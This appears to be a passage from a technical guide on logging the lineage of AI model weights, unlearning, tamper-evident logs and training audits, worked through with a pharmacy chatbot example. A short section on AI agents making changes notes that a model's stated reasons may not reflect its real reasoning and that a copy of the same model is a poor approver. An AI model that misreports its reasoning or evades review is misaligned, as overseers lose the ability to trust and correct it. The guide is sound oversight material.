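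A parent model can also weaken safety without being faulty. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged chat models with the base models they came from, which had no safety training. Scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the level of the base models. The paper argues that this adds no risk because the base models are already public. That is fair for the public as a whole, but less so for the customers of a company that replaces its chat model with the merged one.

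It is less clear whether merging can create unsafe behaviour that no parent had. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that it can. Zhou and Rodolà tested whether merging could produce a useful skill, extracting a secret word that another model had learned to conceal. A model trained on two tasks together reached 23.7% accuracy, while models trained on only one of the tasks reached at most 9.5%, and merges of those models at most 12.6%. This is some evidence that merging alone seldom creates strong new abilities, but it covers only one skill, and testing the parents does not replace testing the merged model.

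### Lineage with several parents

A single "parent" field is enough for a fine-tuned model, but the record for a merged model needs to list each parent's hash and its proportion in the merge. Lineage then becomes a graph in which branches can join as well as split. If staff find a fault in one model, they need to check only the models derived from it.

A model can also descend from the same ancestor by more than one route. Suppose an engineer merges A and B in equal parts to make checkpoint E. Half of E comes directly from A, and another 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% comes from A through B, so A makes up 85% of E and the Spanish model 15%. If E's record listed only A and B, without a link to B's record, it would not show the Spanish model's contribution. After five generations of two-parent merges, a model may have 32 ancestors.

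Often one parent's history is missing. The pharmacy's engineer downloaded the Spanish model from a public site, and its page may not describe the training data. In that case, the engineer should enter "unknown" and keep a copy of the file, because staff can test a model even if they can't trace its origins. If the copy is lost too, they can estimate its weights from the merged model and the other parent. For the first weight in the example, (1.11 − 0.7 × 1.2)/0.3 = 0.9, which is the Spanish model's value. Dividing by 0.3 more than triples any rounding error in B, which could obscure the small differences between a fine-tuned model and its base. The recovered weights also wouldn't show what data the Spanish model had learned from.

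Without a merge recipe, investigators have to estimate each parent's proportion from the weights. In one test by Bin Adil and Aamir, the estimates for a three-parent merge were within 0.011 of the published proportions. In another test, when they left the true parent off the list of candidates, the method assigned 44% to a grandparent.

Gaps of this kind are common on Hugging Face. Ma and colleagues write that public sites host tens of thousands of merges. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) used models from the site's leaderboard that had at least some lineage information, and 81 of the 143 models in one set were merges. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports finding an entry for the starting model in 93.46% of its dataset, which is more than the figure of 60% without a documented parent suggests. But the main field it drew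 on frequently contained a file path or temporary folder on the developer's own computer, which other people can't use to identify the model.

Complete recipes are harder to find because documenting a merge takes more than a name. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) lists the details it collected for each model on the site, including the base model, datasets and licence, but no merging method or proportions. Some authors publish their exact MergeKit files, which let Bin Adil and Aamir check their estimates. When they don't, it is hard to assign responsibility for a fault. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that public models often pass through many stages of modification, sometimes in several countries, and that any one contributor could introduce harmful behaviour.

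## Recording deletions

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy chain to delete her 12 conversations with its assistant. Staff can remove them from the database in minutes, but they were among the 40,000 conversations used to train checkpoint A, from which checkpoints B, C, D and E all descend. Engineers can remove the conversations' influence on the weights in two ways. In exact unlearning, they retrain without the deleted data. In approximate unlearning, they adjust the existing weights so that the model behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on that data.

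### Retraining without the data

Exact unlearning is practical for A. The engineers fine-tune the public base model again on the other 39,988 conversations, then repeat the merges, the quantisation and the edit. The lineage record shows which checkpoints they have to rebuild. Each rebuilt checkpoint needs its own tests and approval.

Repeating the original training of a large model costs far more. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a cheaper form of retraining called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". With the 20 shards and 50 slices of their main experiments, it would work like this for the pharmacy:

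1. A program divides the 40,000 conversations into 20 shards of 2,000, and each shard into 50 slices of 40. It records the shard and slice of every conversation.
2. The engineers train a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange no information.
3. Each model trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2 together, and so on up to all 50. The program saves the weights before adding each slice.
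4. When the system is in use, all 20 models answer and the majority wins.
5. To delete a conversation in shard 7, slice 31, the engineers load the weights that model 7 had after slice 30, remove the conversation, and repeat the training from slice 31 onwards. The other 19 models never saw it and stay as they are.

If every stage makes the same number of passes through its data, this deletion repeats about 64% of the work for one shard, or 3.2% of the total. Savings shrink as requests accumulate. Bourtoule and colleagues measured a 4.63-fold speed-up for eight requests on a dataset of purchases, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the speed-up for 39 requests was 1.36-fold and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about two points. Majority voting also suits models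 that choose a label, whereas a chatbot would have to run 20 models for every answer.

If the list from step 1 gives the wrong shard, the engineers will retrain the wrong model and the conversation will stay in the system. The list should also group data by person. If the program scattered the customer's 12 conversations across shards at random, the engineers would have to retrain about nine models instead of one.

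### Adjusting the existing weights

Approximate methods usually continue training, but with a goal that penalises the model for reproducing the forget set. One of the simplest is gradient ascent, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested in several versions. One version looks for the weights θ that minimise

L(θ) = F(θ) − αR(θ).

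- F is the average log probability that the model gives to the answers in the forget set.
- R is the same average for the retain set, a sample of data whose influence should stay.
- α sets how much the retain set counts.

Making L smaller pushes F down and R up. For example, if the probability of a deleted answer falls from 50% to 1%, its log probability falls from −0.69 to −4.61. F has no lower limit, so training without the second term can wreck the model. In Zhang and colleagues' test on news articles, gradient ascent alone reduced the score on retained knowledge from 55.2 to 0. Adding the second term kept it at 34.2, still a heavy loss. A related method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), uses a bounded penalty for the forget set.

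The record for such a deletion needs the parent's hash, the method, α, the learning rate, the number of steps, and a description of both datasets. The retain set is easy to overlook, but an investigator who finds that the model has lost an unrelated skill will want to know whether that set covered the skill.

### How deleted knowledge returns

Zhang and colleagues found that quantisation can undo an approximate deletion. Across the methods that used a retain set, the models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. The table gives their results for the Harry Potter novels. The score measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the book, with 100 as a perfect match.

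| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, with normal training on the retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, keeping predictions on the retain set close to the original's | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with normal training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, keeping predictions on the retain set close to the original's | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
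| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

Rounding explains the difference. These methods change each weight very little to protect the model's other abilities. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the largest weight is 200, so a 4-bit format has steps of 25 and rounds everything between −12.5 and 12.5 to zero. If unlearning moved a weight from 3 to 9, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. An 8-bit format has steps of about 1.56, so the two values remain different. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the general rule that a change smaller than half a step will often vanish.

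Newer methods may avoid this problem. *KUDA* (2026) reports a method whose deletions largely survived both 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation, although the 4-bit models lost some general ability. The pharmacy would still have to test its 4-bit copy, because a result for one method is weak evidence about another.

Deletions withstand further training less well. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) describes removing hazardous biological knowledge from a model with three methods and then fine-tuning it for 200 steps of eight examples each. Nearly all of the knowledge returned, and none of the methods was robust. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger, who fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the deleted facts and tested them on the others. The recovery rate exceeded 88%.

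*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can also bring deleted material back, even when the data contains none of it. The paper identifies syntax as a hidden cause, so checking the new data for the deleted subject is not enough. A developer who controls the weights can reapply the unlearning update after each fine-tuning, as *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune them without repeating the deletion.

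Someone can also undo a deletion by restoring the old weights. On 26 March the pharmacy's night team restored A because C was crashing. If the engineers had already replaced A with a retrained version, that rollback would have undone the customer's deletion. Merging with an older checkpoint could also partly undo it. The deletion record should therefore list every checkpoint that still contains the data, and the deployment software should block those checkpoints from loading.

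These results suggest a schedule of tests. Each entry needs the root hash of the checkpoint that the testers used.

| When to test | What to test |
|---|---|
| Straight after the deletion | Exact wording, paraphrased questions and retained abilities |
| After each quantisation | The same, on the quantised copy |
| Before publishing the weights | The same, after about 200 steps of further training on unrelated text, related text and part of the forget set |
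| After each later fine-tuning or merge | The same, along with the new task |

The last row includes the new task because a method could protect a deletion by making the model hard to train. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) tests for both problems together. Testers also need a sensible target score. In the results table, the model that had never seen the novels scored 14.3, so a score of 0 is abnormal and could itself reveal a deletion.

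### Why the weights cannot prove a deletion

Good test results after a deletion show only that the testers failed to elicit the knowledge, which the model may still contain. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) found in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that image classifiers could pass tests of their outputs while their internal representations stayed unchanged.

Inspecting the weights does not establish whether a record was deleted. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the same weights can arise with or without a given record. Training moves each weight by the average of the changes computed from the records in a batch. Suppose a batch has two records that would move a weight by 1 and by 5, and the second is the one to delete. The average is 3. A developer who finds two other records that would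 move the weight by 2 and by 4 can use them instead and get the same weight.

The developer can repeat this for every batch that contained the deleted record. The resulting training log omits the record but leads to exactly the weights the developer already had. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They tried it on individual training steps of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, drawing random batches without the record and choosing the closest match. With batches of 1,000, the distance between the weights after the step and the logged ones was only about 0.000001. An auditor who repeats the training has to tolerate small rounding differences, and the differences produced by a forged log can fall within that tolerance.

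Other researchers dispute how serious the threat is. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Baluta and colleagues argue that an auditor should accept no difference at all, and proved that existing attacks cannot achieve an exact match. That standard works well for training that can be repeated bit for bit, as with OPEN-1B, but most training cannot. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) calculates that the chance of randomly drawing a suitable substitute record is vanishingly small unless someone engineers the data, as a dishonest developer would.

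Deletion is still possible under this argument, but an auditor has to examine the process. She needs the list of training data before and after the deletion, the code, and evidence that this code ran on this data. Cryptographic methods such as *zkUnlearner* (2025) aim to supply that evidence. Thudi and colleagues point out that proof of the computation would not be enough, since a developer could find the substitute batches first and then actually train on them. The auditor would also need to know how the developer chose the data. It would help if the developer had deposited a hash of the original data order with an outsider before anyone asked for a deletion.

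### Proving a deletion without keeping the data

The best evidence for a deletion often includes the very thing the customer wants gone. The retests need questions about her conversations, and the SISA list connects her to a shard. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose an audit score that compares how probable the original and the unlearned models find each text. For a passage of n tokens, it is

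G = (1/n) Σ (log p_original − log p_unlearned).

If the original model gave every token a probability of 50% and the new model gives each one 5%, G is log 10, or about 2.3. A deletion is auditable when G is clearly higher for the deleted data than for the retained data. To calculate G, the operator must still have the deleted text and the original weights.

None of the eleven unlearning methods that Tiwary and colleagues tested satisfied all four of their criteria: forgetting, retained ability, auditability, and resistance to outsiders who try to detect what someone deleted. Their own solution improves the scores, but there are two reasons to doubt its value as proof. For methods with a weak audit score, they train the model to increase that score, which makes a high score less convincing afterwards. They also use the original model to draft every answer and reject drafts that resemble the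 deleted data, so the customer's data would still influence a model in daily use.

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure on any of six grounds, such as withdrawn consent or data that are no longer necessary. Article 5(2) also requires the organisation responsible to be able to demonstrate that it follows the data protection principles. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, reviewed the practice of 764 organisations. Its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) recommends that organisations verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. It also recommends that they keep track of requests so that they can repeat an erasure after restoring a back-up, which means keeping some record of the request after the data are erased.

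A record of deletion from a database can be simple. In a case that the EDPB (2024) published, the proof of erasure was a screenshot showing that the complainant's account had been deleted, and the authorities rejected his complaint. A similar screenshot from the pharmacy would show nothing about A.

Replacing the customer's phone number in the log with a hash does little to hide it, because there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds. Hashing the number together with a secret key stops outsiders from doing this, though the pharmacy has the key and can still identify her. A long conversation is much harder to guess from its hash, but anyone with a copy can confirm that it was in the training data. A random request number reveals nothing by itself, but it identifies her as long as the pharmacy has a table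 that links it to her name.

In its review, the EDPB states that basic pseudonymisation or partial masking does not count as deletion, but it does not rule on hashes in deletion logs. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that whether pseudonymised data are personal can depend on who holds them. An outside auditor who sees only keyed hashes may therefore not hold personal data, while the pharmacy probably does. In February 2026 the EDPB was still preparing guidelines on anonymisation. The safest course is to treat hashes and request numbers as personal data, keep them apart from other systems, and set a date for deleting them.

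The pharmacy would then need a legal reason to keep them. Article 17 has exceptions for data needed to meet a legal obligation or handle legal claims. The EDPB criticises organisations that apply such exceptions automatically. The pharmacy could easily justify keeping a short entry about the request for as long as the customer could sue. Keeping all 12 conversations in case someone asks for proof would defeat the purpose of her request.

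Invented records are better for later tests. Before training, the engineers could add conversations with fictional customers to the data. Whenever they delete a real customer's data, they would delete a fictional customer's data in the same way and keep a copy of the fictional text for retests. This checks whether the deletion procedure works, but it doesn't prove that a particular person's data are gone. The pharmacy might divide its material as follows.

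| Material | After the deletion |
|---|---|
| The 12 conversations | Delete once the first tests are complete |
| A and its descendants | Delete, or lock away with a documented legal reason and an end date |
| Request number and dates | Keep for a fixed period, apart from other systems |
| Method, code, settings and hashes of the old and new checkpoints | Keep |
| Test results | Keep, without quoting the conversations |
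| Fictional customers' conversations | Keep for retests |

The second row conflicts with the advice to archive every checkpoint that served customers. If A gave someone else the wrong dose, the pharmacy may need A for that claim. The pharmacy should then record why it kept A and who can load it.

### Orders to delete models

A regulator can also order a company to delete a whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did so in 2021 in its case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. In *Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure for AI*, Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues took the decision as a sign that regulators would not hesitate to order a model deleted.

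The order covered models and algorithms that Everalbum had developed "in whole or in part" with the data. It gave the company 90 days to delete them and required a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. Such a statement makes someone liable for lying, but it doesn't help an honest company that has lost track of its models. If the pharmacy received an order like this for the 40,000 conversations, it would have to find B, C, D and E as well as A, and perhaps any student model trained on their answers. It could identify all of these reliably only with a lineage record.

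The company should keep the hashes of the models it deletes, so that the FTC could recognise an exact copy that turned up later.

Such orders may become rarer. In March 2026, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador described the deletion of data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that the agency could abandon this remedy. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a federal directive to reassess existing FTC actions so that they do not unduly burden AI innovation. The agency still pursues companies that make false statements about their AI products.

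## Protecting the log from alteration and omission

A company that has given a customer the wrong dose, or has to delete a model and everything descended from it, may be tempted to alter its own log. Hashes and outside timestamps can reveal such alterations. They don't prevent or detect an engineer writing a false entry or leaving out a change to the weights, so the company also has to control who can deploy weights.

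### Chaining the entries together

The simplest protection is a hash chain, which Ojewale and colleagues use in their library. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. For the first entry, it uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. Here are three entries from the pharmacy's log, with invented four-character hashes.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
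|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 March: C replaces B | GENESIS | 7a1c |
| 2 | 26 March: A replaces C | 7a1c | e05b |
| 3 | 28 March: C replaces A | e05b | 94d2 |

Suppose a manager wants to hide that A was live on 27 March, and changes "A" to "B" in the second entry.

1. A program that recalculates the hash of entry 2 now gets 2f88 instead of e05b, so the log fails the check.
2. If the manager replaces e05b with 2f88, entry 3 still contains e05b as its previous hash.
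3. If she corrects that as well, the hash of entry 3 changes from 94d2 to b613.

The altered chain is now consistent, and only someone who has kept a copy of 94d2 can tell that it changed.

In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a similar library by editing, reordering, deleting or inserting entries without rebuilding the rest of the chain. The check detected the change in all 2,000 trials. Removing entries from the end is harder to detect, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. To detect it, an auditor has to know the latest hash or how many entries there should be.

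Writing an entry took about 22 microseconds in Nakrani's main test, and checking 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds. A forger could rebuild a chain of 100,000 entries on that machine in about four seconds.

### Depositing the latest hash with an outsider

Nakrani acknowledges that anyone who controls the storage can alter the log and then rebuild the whole chain. Signatures on individual entries help when different people hold the keys, since the manager could not re-sign the chief pharmacist's entries. They don't help if the company as a whole wants to alter the log, because it controls all the keys.

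The usual remedy is to send the latest hash to an independent timestamping service, which signs it together with the date. The service learns nothing about the contents of the log. If the pharmacy did this every midnight, five timestamps would cover the entry of 26 March by the time the complaint arrived on 31 March. The manager could rebuild the chain, but its hashes would no longer match the timestamped ones. She could still rewrite any entry made since the last midnight, so a company that changes its models often should get a timestamp after every deployment.

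A more determined company could keep two versions of its log, get timestamps for both, and decide later which one to show. The timestamping service would receive only hashes that appear unrelated. A transparency log makes this harder because it publishes every hash under its submitter's name, and two competing hashes for the same night would look suspicious.

A customer may ask the pharmacy to erase her data, but removing an entry from the log breaks the chain. The pharmacy should keep personal details in a separate file and record in the log only a hash computed from that file and a long random number. It can later delete the file and the random number without changing the chain.

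### Merkle trees and transparency logs

A transparency log may contain entries from thousands of companies, and nobody wants to download all of them to check one. Most of these logs use a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. The log's software hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one root hash is left. With four entries and a hash function H, the calculation is:

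- h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄ are the hashes of the entries.
- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄).
- root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄).

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies h₄ and h₁₂. The investigator hashes entry 3 to get h₃, combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get the root. If her result matches the root the operator has signed and published, entry 3 is in the log, and she has learned nothing useful about the other three entries.

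Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes, plus the entry's position in the log. With an ordinary hash chain, an investigator checking the middle entry against the latest hash would have to download all 524,288 later entries, or about 262 MB at an assumed 500 bytes per entry.

The operator can also prove that the log has only grown. Suppose it goes from four entries to eight. The old root is now the hash of the left half of the new tree, so the operator supplies the hash of the right half, and the investigator combines the two and compares the result with the new root. If someone had changed one of the first four entries, the two would not match. Other sizes can require more hashes, but for a log of a million entries the proof is still well under a kilobyte.

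A dishonest log operator could show one root to regulators and another to everyone else. Both groups would receive valid proofs, and they would find the discrepancy only by comparing roots. Some logs therefore have independent witnesses, who check that existing entries haven't been changed or removed and add their own signatures to each root. Sigstore's log can also reveal that an insider has released a model in a company's name, but only if someone at the company looks for unexpected entries.

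Sigstore's developers recommend uploading the proof of inclusion and the signing certificate along with the model. Anyone who downloads the model can then verify the signature even after the certificate expires.

### False entries and changes nobody logged

Suppose the pharmacy's engineer merges A and the Spanish model in the proportions 60/40 but logs them as 70/30, or copies new weights onto the server and logs nothing. In both cases the chain is intact, the timestamps are genuine and every Merkle proof succeeds. Nakrani acknowledges that the library relies on people and programs to record events honestly, and protects only what they have recorded.

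A company can deal with much of this by making the log entry a condition of the change. It would need four rules:

1. Engineers can request a job, but they cannot write to the storage from which the servers load weights. Only an automated pipeline can.
2. The pipeline runs the job, calculates the root hash of the result, writes the log entry and then copies the weights to that storage.
3. A second person reads the test results and approves that particular root hash. The software rejects an approval from whoever requested the job.
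4. Before loading any weights, the server calculates their root hash and looks for the entry and the approval. If either is missing, it does not load them.

Under these rules the engineer could not have mislabeled her merge, because the pipeline would have copied the proportions from the settings it used. C could not have gone live on 24 March under B's approval, because B and C have different hashes. A could have returned on 26 March without anyone waking the chief pharmacist, because its own approval was still valid.

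Rules this strict will sometimes stop a service unnecessarily. The automatic update that switched Ghifiardi and Rachman's models to new weight files would have failed the fourth check. A company therefore needs an emergency procedure that lets one person load an unapproved checkpoint for perhaps 12 hours while the software alerts a colleague. The log should record each use, and investigators would probably want to read those entries first.

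The people who administer the storage, the pipeline and the servers can still switch the checks off. If they belong to separate teams, at least two of them have to cooperate to hide a change. The storage system's access records also provide an easy cross-check, since every new weight file should match a log entry from the pipeline. If the pharmacy chain has too few engineers to divide the work this way, it could pay someone else to run the pipeline.

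### AIBoMGen

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built such a service at Ghent University and the research centre imec, and describe it in *AIBoMGen*. A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings, but cannot run her own code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and produces a signed in-toto attestation and a CycloneDX bill of materials. Only the platform can write to the storage, and the developer collects her files through links that expire. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the record.

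The ban on custom code makes the record credible, because a developer who could run her own programs during training could also falsify the result. Vandendriessche and colleagues chose the ban over trusted hardware, which they may add later so that developers can use more of their own scripts.

Producing the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. That is about 3% of the shortest run and 0.2% of the longest. The tests used small models and one consumer graphics card, and hashing takes longer for bigger files. But at an assumed 500 MB per second, hashing even a 131 GB model would take less than five minutes, which is very little compared with the time needed to train it.

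The platform is a proof of concept with large gaps. It handles only TensorFlow models for classification and regression (predicting numbers) on tables or images, so it could not have run any of the pharmacy's operations. The record stops at the end of training and does not link automatically to the parent model's record. The platform does not detect harmful data that are in a valid format. A flaw in the interface could let someone bypass the record, and anyone who stole the platform's single signing key could forge unlimited records. The platform does not yet enter its signatures in a transparency log, which would help expose such forgeries.

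More engineering could close most of these gaps, but the loss of freedom is harder to fix. Large AI companies change their training code constantly and would probably not wait for a platform to vet every change. Such a platform suits smaller companies better, since many fine-tune public models with standard recipes. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest a government consumer protection agency could back the platform.

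### When an AI agent makes the change

Jobs may now be requested by an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, instead of a human engineer. A log designed only for human authors would then be misleading about who made the change.

In Nakrani's library, the "actor" behind an entry can be a person, a model or a piece of software. For an agent, the log needs more than a name:

- the root hash of the agent's own weights, or the model name and date if another company runs it;
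- its system prompt and the tools it could use;
- the person who assigned the task, and the instructions;
- a link to the full record of the session.

An AI agent should have its own account and signing key. If it uses an engineer's, the log will show her as the author of work she may never have seen. The pipeline should write the technical entries for changes made by agents, just as it does for changes made by people. An agent's stated reason for a change is worth keeping, but an investigator should treat it as an unverified claim, because language models do not always describe their own reasoning accurately.

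A second copy of the same model is a poor second approver because it has the same weights and is likely to miss the same faults. A model from another developer might catch more, but nobody can hold it responsible. A person should therefore approve whatever goes live, which is difficult when agents work quickly. If an agent proposes 60 changes in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has eight minutes for each and will soon stop reading them properly. Letting agents experiment on checkpoints that the servers cannot load, and requiring a person's approval only for the few that the company wants to deploy, is more realistic. The log will also show whether someone approved 60 changes in one afternoon, which would suggest that they did not review them properly.

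### Linking the logs of different companies

Several companies often contribute to one model, and none of them wants to show the others its whole log. Ojewale and colleagues propose that the companies exchange signed pointers. Each pointer identifies an entry in a company's private log and includes a few facts that are safe to share.

Suppose the pharmacy licenses checkpoint B to a hospital. The hospital wants evidence of how the pharmacy made B, and the pharmacy does not want to reveal its customers' conversations. It could sign a pointer like this:

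| Part of the pointer | Example |
|---|---|
| Where the log is | Address of the pharmacy's audit server |
| Which entry | Assistant log, entry 212 |
| Hash of the model | 3f6c |
| General statement | "Tests of children's doses complete" |

The hospital checks that 3f6c matches the files it received, and copies the pointer into its own log next to the record of B's deployment. If B later harms a patient, a regulator with the necessary legal power can ask the pharmacy for entry 212. The pharmacy cannot plausibly deny that it signed the pointer.

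The pharmacy could still produce a different entry and call it number 212. To prevent this, the pointer should also include the entry's hash. The entry should contain a long random number so that the hospital cannot work out short contents, such as "passed" or "failed", from the hash. If the pharmacy's log is a Merkle tree, the pharmacy can prove to the regulator that entry 212 belongs in the log without revealing the entries around it. Ojewale and colleagues add that a company can also log each release of evidence, which leaves a record of who inspected what.

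A pointer is useless if the pharmacy has lost the entry or gone out of business. The hospital's contract should require the pharmacy to keep its log for a specified period. Alternatively, both companies could send their entries to a ledger run by a neutral party, as Ojewale and colleagues also suggest.

### Signatures that have to last ten years

A court may need to rely in 2036 on a log entry signed in 2026. By then, people may have learned to forge that kind of signature. A forger could sign a false entry and date it 2026, so even a genuine signature from 2026 would no longer prove by itself that the entry is authentic.

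This problem became more urgent on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies name no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular log depends on one of them. They see no immediate threat to the public, and they say the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

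*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency has told operators of national security systems to list all their public-key algorithms, a family that includes digital signatures. This suggests that signatures are at greater risk than hashes, but it is only an inference without the names of the algorithms.

A company can keep an old signature useful by adding a new timestamp before the old method fails. The pharmacy's renewals might look like this:

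| Year | What the pharmacy obtains | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | A signature on the log's root hash, and a timestamp, both using an older method | The root existed in 2026 |
| 2027 | A post-quantum timestamp covering the root, the signature and the first timestamp | All three existed in 2027 |
| 2033 | A timestamp using whatever method is then considered safest, covering everything above | The 2027 timestamp existed in 2033 |

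In 2036 an investigator starts with the newest timestamp and works backwards, checking at each step whether anyone could have forged the older signature or timestamp by the date of the next one. Because one root covers the whole log, renewing a million entries takes no more work than renewing ten. If the pharmacy waits until forgery is possible, a new timestamp cannot restore the lost evidence, which is a good reason to make the first renewal now. According to Otto, the US government has already brought forward its own deadline for the switch, from 2035 to 2030.

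The new standards may not last either. ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, relies on the mathematics of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a new attack on some lattice problems with outside cryptographers. Their response, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), concludes that using the attack against the current standards would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. It would also require a large quantum computer. The cryptographers still expect the attack to improve, and Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run. The joint statement describes the December findings as unrelated to this work.

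Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, though this affected no production systems.

CIRG advises organisations to use the highest security level they can, combine methods that rely on different mathematics, and design systems that let them replace any one method quickly. The pharmacy could combine methods by signing each root with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions, so that a forger would have to break both. An SLH-DSA signature can take up to about 50 KB, but one a night would add only about 18 MB a year.

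All of this still depends on the hash function. If SHA-256 showed signs of weakness, the company would have to rehash its original files with a new function while people still trusted the old one, which it could not do for checkpoints it had already deleted. The company should therefore record a second hash for every checkpoint from the start, using a function with a different design, such as SHA3-256. This adds 32 bytes per checkpoint.

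## Checking a record against the weights

The pharmacy's log could pass every check and still describe a training run for checkpoint A that never took place. To detect this, an investigator has to compare the record with the weights. For a merge or a quantisation, she can repeat the calculation. Fine-tuning rarely gives the same weights twice, so checking a fine-tuning record requires other methods.

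### Replaying parts of a training run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). During training, the developer saves checkpoints, the settings and the order of the data. For A, which took 1,250 steps, an audit might go like this:

1. The auditor receives the starting weights, the checkpoints from steps 250, 500, 750 and 1,000, the final weights, and the conversations in order.
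2. She picks the stretches in which the weights moved furthest, because a forger who invents checkpoints tends to leave large jumps between them.
3. She loads the checkpoint at the start of such a stretch and repeats the training up to the next one.
4. She measures the distance between her weights and the developer's, and accepts the stretch if the distance is below a set tolerance.

The tolerance allows for rounding differences between chips. If honest reruns typically ended 0.02 apart and unrelated runs 3 apart, a tolerance of 0.1 would separate them well. But rounding differences grow with every step, so widely spaced checkpoints need a looser tolerance, which makes cheating easier. Later research showed that dishonest developers could forge records that passed the early schemes' checks.

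*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) focuses on checking the data. It uses the fact that a language model is briefly better at predicting text it has just been trained on than text it saw earlier. If A's record lists 16,000 conversations for steps 501 to 750, the checkpoint from step 750 should assign them a noticeably higher probability than the checkpoint from step 500 did. The auditor can test this without retraining, and replay only the stretches of training that look suspicious.

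*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a gap in this check. If a developer trains on everything in the record plus something extra, the test often misses the addition because the declared data still leave the expected traces. For every training step, the paper's own system saves a hash of the data and a short fingerprint of the weights before and after, calculated by multiplying the weights by a fixed set of random vectors. It then replays a random 1% of the steps. On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

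Replaying 1% of the steps is enough for a long run but not for a short one. If a replay always exposes a false step, the chance of catching a developer who falsified k steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

where p is the share of steps replayed. With p at 1%, the chance is 95% for 300 false steps. Suppose someone slipped undeclared conversations into only 10 of A's 1,250 steps. The chance of catching them would be less than 10%. Replaying 20% of the steps would raise it to 89%, and for a run as small as A the pharmacy could easily afford that.

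The recording program runs on the developer's own machines, which is harder to accept. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer cannot imitate or alter it. That assumption may be reasonable for the research leaderboard they also built, but a regulator who suspects the developer of fraud would want a stronger guarantee.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show an outsider that they did a calculation correctly, without revealing the private numbers in it. The pharmacy could prove that it fine-tuned a particular base model on a particular dataset while keeping the weights and the conversations secret.

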